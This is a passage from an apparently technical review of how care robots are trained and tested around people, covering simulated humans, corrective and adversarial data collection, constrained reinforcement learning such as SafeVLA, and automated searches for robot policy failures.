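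Realistic movement data is even scarcer. *Understanding the Representation of Older Adults in Motion Capture Locomotion Datasets* (Yu, Wang and Zheng, 2025) surveyed 41 public collections of recorded human motion. Only eight were known to include older adults, 121 people in total. The full-body recordings of these people show only walking and standing, so a developer who wanted to simulate an 80-year-old reaching across a table would find no example in them.

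Four other collections contain a total of about 12 minutes of forward walking by younger performers imitating old people. Yu and colleagues compared these clips with the same performers' normal walking. When imitating old people, the performers walked more slowly and bent their knees through a smaller range, as happens in real ageing. But in one collection they took 144 steps a minute as old people and 109 as themselves, although older people usually take fewer. In another, their steps were about half as wide as normal, which requires more balance. Their walking speed also varied too little. A robot trained on such motion might overestimate how steady an older person is.

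This comparison is useful because it replaces a judgement that the motion "looks old" with measurements. But it covers only a few minutes of walking. Anyone simulating falls or wheelchair use would need equivalent measurements for those movements.

Simulated people also tend not to react. In *SONG* (2026), a platform for testing robots that move among pedestrians, the pedestrians follow fixed paths whatever the robot does. *PopNavShift* (2026) varies how pedestrians behave, but represents each one as a disc and leaves out the shape of assistive devices, so a wheelchair user would have no footrests for the robot to hit. It also doesn't calibrate its behaviours against observations of real people.

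Even crude practice can help somewhat. *Habitat-GS* (2026) reports that training among three realistic-looking walking figures reduced a simulated robot's collisions with such figures. This training took only a tenth as many steps as the robot's earlier training without them. *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* (2026) describes WheelPose, which renders images of wheelchair users to train systems that locate people's joints. It warns that rendered images often look different enough from photographs to limit how well such training carries over, and favours editing real images instead. Either method could help a detector find someone in a wheelchair, but neither provides movements for a robot arm to copy.

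### Tests with real people

Two projects from 2026 used simulated people to train robots that then touched real people. *GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns a written request, such as scratching someone's forearm, into a simulated body, a room and a robot movement. A vision-language model checks each body for impossible joint positions and for parts that pass through each other. Each policy trained on 1,000 simulated demonstrations with 100 different bodies, then worked on 12 volunteers without any training on real data. The table shows the average share of target points on the body that the robot reached.

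| Task | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping the back and legs | 86% | 80% |
| Scratching a forearm | 92% | 79% |
| Scratching a forearm that moves partway through | 92% | 63% |

The simulation predicted real performance reasonably well when people kept still, but poorly when they moved. Part of the difference between simulated and real results comes from scoring, because a simulated point counted if the tool passed within 2 cm, while a real one required contact. But scoring doesn't explain why movement made no difference to the average in simulation and lowered it by 16 points in reality. The simulated arm moved only 2 to 3 cm, whereas volunteers chose how far to move, and none of the training demonstrations included a moving person.

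The volunteers were between 18 and 35, with an average age of 22. They rated whether the robot did what the request described, not whether the simulated bodies resembled anyone. The study is good evidence that simulated bodies can prepare a robot for young adults who are sitting or lying still, but it doesn't show that they can prepare it for someone with a tremor, who moves all the time.

Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, simulated people who respond to the robot as it helps them stand up. They varied the simulated person's strength and trained each policy on the same number of demonstrations. In tests with people of four strengths, the policy trained only with full-strength people succeeded 90.3% of the time. Training with people at a quarter of that strength gave 94.0%, and a mixture of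 the two gave 95.7%.

That is a drop from roughly 29 failures to 13 in about 300 tests per policy. The experiment is close to a direct test of the fourth premise, because the researchers filled a gap in the data without changing the amount of data. It also suggests that developers should include the most demanding cases even if they are rare, since training with weak people alone did almost as well as training with the mixture.

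Ban and colleagues judged the realism of the simulated movements with a network that compares them with motion recordings of six participants. A high score therefore doesn't show that a movement is typical of someone who needs help to stand. Reducing the limits on joint strength is also a crude model of disability. A stroke, for example, often weakens one side of the body more than the other.

The policy didn't transfer directly to a real robot. In a trial with a mannequin, the arms often stopped too low to support a person. After the researchers added five real demonstrations, about six minutes of data, the robot helped one able-bodied person to stand, at reduced speed and with an operator ready to stop it.

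*Physical Twins* (2026) argues that training data for care robots must include people with conditions such as muscular dystrophy, whose joints have a much smaller range and move inconsistently. It proposes training robots on physical dummies that can reproduce many different joint limits and measure what the robot does to them. A dummy would provide real contact forces without putting a patient at risk during early tests. But people with these conditions would still need to take part in measurements first, so that the dummy's designers know how far each joint moves and when it resists.

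## What adversarial and corrective data can add

Simulated people help with gaps that developers already know about. A trained policy also has weaknesses that nobody predicted, such as gripping plates slightly too high, which lead it into situations no demonstrator would have visited. Developers can find these weaknesses by running the policy, then collect data that shows how to handle those situations.

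### Dataset aggregation

Ross and colleagues introduced the standard method, dataset aggregation or DAgger, in the same paper as their bounds on compounding error. It is a loop:

1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Have an expert give the right action for each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones.
5. Retrain on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

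The expert can share control while the policy runs. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the mixture in round *t* as

$$\pi_t = \beta_t\,\pi^{*} + (1-\beta_t)\,\hat{\pi}_t$$

where π\* is the expert, π̂ is the current policy and *β* is the expert's share of control. With *β* at 1, the recordings are ordinary demonstrations. As *β* falls, they contain more of the policy's own mistakes.

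For example, if the policy grips plates too high and they tilt, DAgger records these situations, which ordinary demonstrations lack, and the expert shows how to lower and regrip the plates.

In *DreamVLA*, Park, Rasyad and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of data on a simulated Unitree G1. Their expert was a controller with access to exact object positions. When the VLA failed a task, they restored the simulation to a random moment in the attempt and let the expert take over. They kept the recording if the expert finished the task. The table shows each VLA's success over 100 rollouts per task.

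| Task | 200 ordinary demonstrations | 800 ordinary | 200 ordinary and 600 corrective | The expert itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0% | 0% | 54% | 89% |
| Open a drawer | 51% | 54% | 60% | 74% |
| Press a button | 59% | 57% | 69% | 81% |
| Walk, then pick up | 0% | 0% | 18% | 76% |

Adding 600 more ordinary demonstrations did not improve picking, but adding 600 corrective ones instead raised its success rate to about half. The amount of data can't explain this gain, because most corrective recordings began partway through an attempt and so tended to be shorter. The differences on the drawer and button tasks could be due to chance.

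A dataset that keeps only successful recoveries leaves out moments when the arm is already certain to hit someone's wrist, because no expert can recover from them. The expert has to take over earlier for the policy to learn how to prevent the contact.

### Making mistakes safely

DAgger only works if the policy makes mistakes while it runs. Those mistakes were harmless in Ross and colleagues' first tests, which used a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that unsafe exploration by a robot has physical consequences, unlike those of a language model writing bad text. An operator with a stop button is poor protection because they may have well under a second to react.

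Running an untested policy near people is therefore unacceptable without safeguards that work independently of it, such as force limits and a safety filter. Using a dummy in place of a person until the policy has passed its tests is better still. A filter can also make the corrections more useful. If it stops the arm 10 cm from a dummy hand, an operator can take over and show how to go around the hand and finish the task. The policies in the InteR-VLA experiments often failed at this point, after the filter had pushed them off their usual path.

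Another option is to let the robot make its mistakes in simulation, where nobody can get hurt. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA inside a video world model, a learned simulator like the one in *WorldLine*, and estimates the risk of collision from the model's internal representation. But a world model trained on recordings with few near-misses may predict them badly, so the original gap could reappear.

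### Ways to collect corrections

Several methods produce corrective data without following DAgger exactly.

| Method | Who is controlling the robot when the problem arises | Problems in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Noise during demonstrations | A person, while software disturbs the commands | Small random deviations |
| Human takeover | The policy | The policy's own mistakes |
| Demonstrations from bad states | Nobody, since the recording starts afterwards | Those that collectors stage or copy from earlier failures |
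| A second person who disturbs the scene | A person | Moved objects and changed instructions |

Adding noise is relatively safe because a person stays in control and the disturbances can be small. It can also stop errors from compounding, as Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved. However, random noise is unlikely to reproduce a systematic mistake, such as reaching for the place where a cup used to be.

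Operator takeovers capture a policy's mistakes directly. In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an operator takes control when failure looks imminent, moves the robot back to a familiar position, completes the current step and ends the episode. The policy then trains only on the operator's actions, except in episodes where it finished the whole task unaided. This keeps the policy from learning the approach towards someone's hand along with the retreat, as it would from a full recording of a near-miss.

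Hu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a real pair of robot arms: hanging a shirt, sealing a container and packing a takeaway box. Trained on five hours of data, the policy hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system had reached 75% with about 89 hours of ordinary demonstrations, though on a different robot. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues found that their method needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations did. It also consistently beat HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the operator takes over but doesn't have to back the robot up before continuing.

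Backing up helps because it lets the robot try again. If each attempt at a step succeeds half the time and the robot can always back out, it succeeds within three attempts 87.5% of the time. But if each attempt also has a 1% chance of hitting someone, making three attempts raises that chance to nearly 3%. Retrying makes a robot more useful, but it makes the robot safer only if the robot has also learned to back away from people.

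Ordinary datasets contain some recoveries. In a 1% sample of DROID, Hu and colleagues found at least one recovery in 3.68% of episodes and at least one correction that advanced the task in 16.58%. These figures concern tasks, so they don't measure how many recoveries, if any, involved a person in the robot's way.

Other developers combine takeovers with reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and training makes the more successful ones more likely. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), which describes an earlier Physical Intelligence model, reports that the combination roughly halved failures on tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry. People still had to judge the attempts, intervene and reset the scene.

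*BEE* (2026) uses human corrections to limit what the policy may try. The policy has to stay close to the corrections where they are consistent and has more freedom where they vary. The method averaged 91.2% on its real-robot tasks, compared with 57.5% for the better of two alternatives. Around people, though, corrections may vary because operators disagree about what is safe. If one operator stops the robot 10 cm from a hand and another stops it 40 cm away, the policy shouldn't be free to choose any distance.

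Starting demonstrations from bad states gives collectors the most control. For example, they could place the gripper 10 cm from a dummy hand and record only the retreat. Hu and colleagues doubt that staged failures resemble the ones a policy produces, which is a good reason to copy the starting positions from recorded failures where possible. *FailSafe* (2025) instead generates failures automatically and checks that each recovery action leads to a completed task. It uses the results to train a separate vision-language model to detect failures and help the robot recover.

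### A second person who disturbs the scene

In *Adversarial Data Collection*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) had one person operate a robot to put fruit on a plate while a second person made the task harder. When the gripper came within 15 cm of the fruit, the second person moved or turned it. The second person also moved the plate, or changed the instruction after the robot had picked something up.

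The team fine-tuned one copy of π0 on 80 episodes with disturbances and another on 120 ordinary episodes. The two sets had similar numbers of frames, and each took a little over an hour to record and label, but the disturbed episodes needed two people. The team ran ten trials of each test task. Averaged over still and changing scenes, the policy trained with disturbances succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 24% for the policy trained on ordinary episodes. Training on a fifth of the disturbed data gave a 65% success rate.

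The disturbances may not explain all of the improvement. The ordinary demonstrations used one table height and kept the fruit near the middle of the table. The policy trained on them picked up the fruit every time in tests with the fruit near the middle and the table at the standard height, but never when the fruit was elsewhere. Ordinary demonstrations with more varied starting positions might have closed much of the gap, but the experiment didn't test this.

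The study also measured success but not contact or injury. Its policy could take fruit from a person's moving hand, which is useful, but learning to follow an object through every disturbance doesn't necessarily make a robot cautious. If the second person's hands are visible in the recordings, most of those episodes probably show the operator reaching despite them, and the policy would learn to do the same. To teach caution, the second person could push a dummy hand into the arm's path while the operator slows down or retreats.

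### SafeVLA and explicit limits on harm

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, deliberately brought out unsafe behaviour in simulation and then trained against it. They drew on 150,000 generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects. A mobile robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The simulator recorded a cost of 1 for each violation of five rules:

- **Corners:** the robot gets stuck or collides repeatedly in a tight space.
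- **Blind spots:** it hits something that it saw earlier but can't see now.
- **Fragile collections:** it damages or displaces delicate things near its target.
- **Critical points:** it knocks down something precariously placed, such as a knife at the edge of a counter.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something hazardous, such as a lit stove.

None of these five rules is defined by contact with a person. They cover some indirect dangers, such as a falling knife, but a policy could satisfy all of them without having learned to stop when a person's hand is in the robot's way.

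Training then looks for the policy that does the tasks best while keeping the costs within limits:

$$\max_{\theta}\; J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\theta) \le b_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

*J<sub>r</sub>* is the expected total reward for doing the task, *J<sub>c<sub>i</sub></sub>* is the expected total cost under rule *i*, and *b<sub>i</sub>* is the limit on that cost. To enforce a limit, training subtracts the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a weight *λ*, and adjusts the weight as it goes:

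$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - b)$$

Here *α* sets the size of each adjustment. If *α* is 0.01 and the limit is 2.3 violations, the weight rises by about 0.1 when the robot averages 12. Once the average falls below the limit, the weight falls, though never below zero, and training puts more emphasis on the task again.

The table compares SafeVLA with two versions of FLaRe, an earlier reinforcement learning method. The standard version is trained without safety costs, and the other subtracts them directly from the reward. Each cell gives the success rate and the average safety cost per episode.

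| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with penalties | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82%, 12.4 | 75%, 4.8 | 87%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91%, 7.1 | 92%, 7.5 | 93%, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 61%, 43.4 | 45%, 18.2 | 64%, 8.1 |

In houses that the robot hadn't trained in, SafeVLA's total cost across the tasks was 84% lower than standard FLaRe's, with no loss of success. When Zhang and colleagues gave the robot impossible tasks, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2 and FLaRe's was 71.7, so SafeVLA also did far less damage when it failed.

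They also trained a version with the same limits in simpler one-room scenes without the hazards. On the task of finding an object, this version had a cost of 5.0 and a success rate of 65%, compared with 1.9 and 87% for the version trained with the hazards. This supports the fourth premise, because changing the training situations made the policy safer without changing the training method. Some of the difference probably comes from the simpler rooms, which gave the robot less practice at navigating.

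The limits are lenient for a robot that works around people. Zhang and colleagues set them at 20% of FLaRe's violations, which allows about 2.3 violations per episode in the object-finding task. The limits apply to the average, so 99 episodes with no violations and one with 230 would satisfy the limit for that task. A light bump and a falling knife each count as one violation. The team ran the policy on a real robot for one picking task but did not report the number of trials.

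*VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective and has no mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) still handles safety in training, but adds a second network that learns to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current state. If it can, training rewards only task progress, and if it can't, training pushes only towards safety. In five simulated environments, this reduced average cost by 21% to 74% compared with SafeVLA and raised the rate of successful, violation-free episodes by an average of 13 percentage points.

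The second network has to be trained on experience close to the boundary between safe and unsafe states, which Tayal and Nambi note is hard to get where unsafe events are very rare. Near-misses with people are very rare, so developers would have to stage them with dummies or simulated people.

### Searching for failures automatically

SafeVLA's developers chose the hazards, but software can also search for them by changing a scene, running the policy and keeping the changes that make it fail. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes small changes to the shapes of objects until a policy that handled the originals fails badly. Shapes found in simulation also caused failures on real robots. RoboMD, which *I-FailSense* (2025) describes, uses reinforcement learning to train a second system to look for a robot policy's failures.

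*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) presents a method that searches for many different scenes, since a search for the single worst scene might return many versions of one problem. The method favours scenes in which the policy usually fails but occasionally succeeds, saves the successful rollouts and fine-tunes the policy on them. In LIBERO, this made three VLAs more robust than competing methods did, and the paper also reports an advantage on real robots.

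Suppose developers run a search that varies the position of a simulated hand, the objects on a table and the lighting. They find that when the hand comes out from behind a saucepan in dim light, the arm hits it in 8 of 10 rollouts. They keep one of the other two rollouts, in which the arm slowed down and went around the hand. They discard the last one, in which the arm missed the fingers by 3 mm at full speed, because imitating it would teach the policy to pass just as close. They then have a planner or an operator record another 50 careful responses with other pans, hands and lamps. Finally, they retrain the policy and test it on arrangements that were in neither the search nor the new recordings.

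Searches can also vary the instructions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, FLaRe's average cost on finding an object rose from 12.4 to 41.5, while SafeVLA's rose from 1.9 to 2.5. People will phrase the same request in many ways, so a developer could generate ordinary rewordings of "put the plate in the rack", run each one in the same scene, and add demonstrations for those that make the robot behave worse.

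### What found failures can't settle

A search can only find failures that its generator can produce and its rules count as failures. If the simulator's wheelchairs have no footrests, the arm will never hit a footrest, however long the search runs. A search that counts only collisions won't flag a robot that tidies away someone's cane. Developers can add what real incidents reveal, but the scenarios and rules, like an audit's categories, will never be complete.

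Correcting the failures that a search finds may not prevent similar ones, although there is some evidence that it can. In 81 types of scene unlike those in its training, SafeVLA's average safety cost was 1.0, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe. Zhang and colleagues also report that costs fell under five new rules, such as not hitting walls, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The original rules had already flagged at least 95% of the same events, so the new rules mostly covered behaviour that training had penalised. A better test for safety around people would be to train the robot with hands that come from the left and from the front, then test it with hands that come from behind.

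Training on the cases used for testing makes the test much less informative. If developers find 200 failures, retrain the policy on all of them and run the same 200 scenes again, a perfect score may only show that the policy has learned those scenes. Holding back 50 at random doesn't solve this if they are near-copies of the other 150. A safer method is to group the failures by cause and keep whole groups for testing, such as every scene with a hidden hand. Even then, developers should search for failures again after retraining, because the policy may have new weaknesses.

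Some of the published gains depend on this kind of similarity. Huang, Liao and colleagues tested their policies in changing scenes with much the same disturbances they had used to collect the data, and Park and colleagues drew their test positions from the same distribution as their training positions. Their results are good evidence that corrective data fixes the problems it covers, but much weaker evidence that a policy will handle events nobody thought to simulate, such as a child reaching over the edge of the table in an unexpected way.
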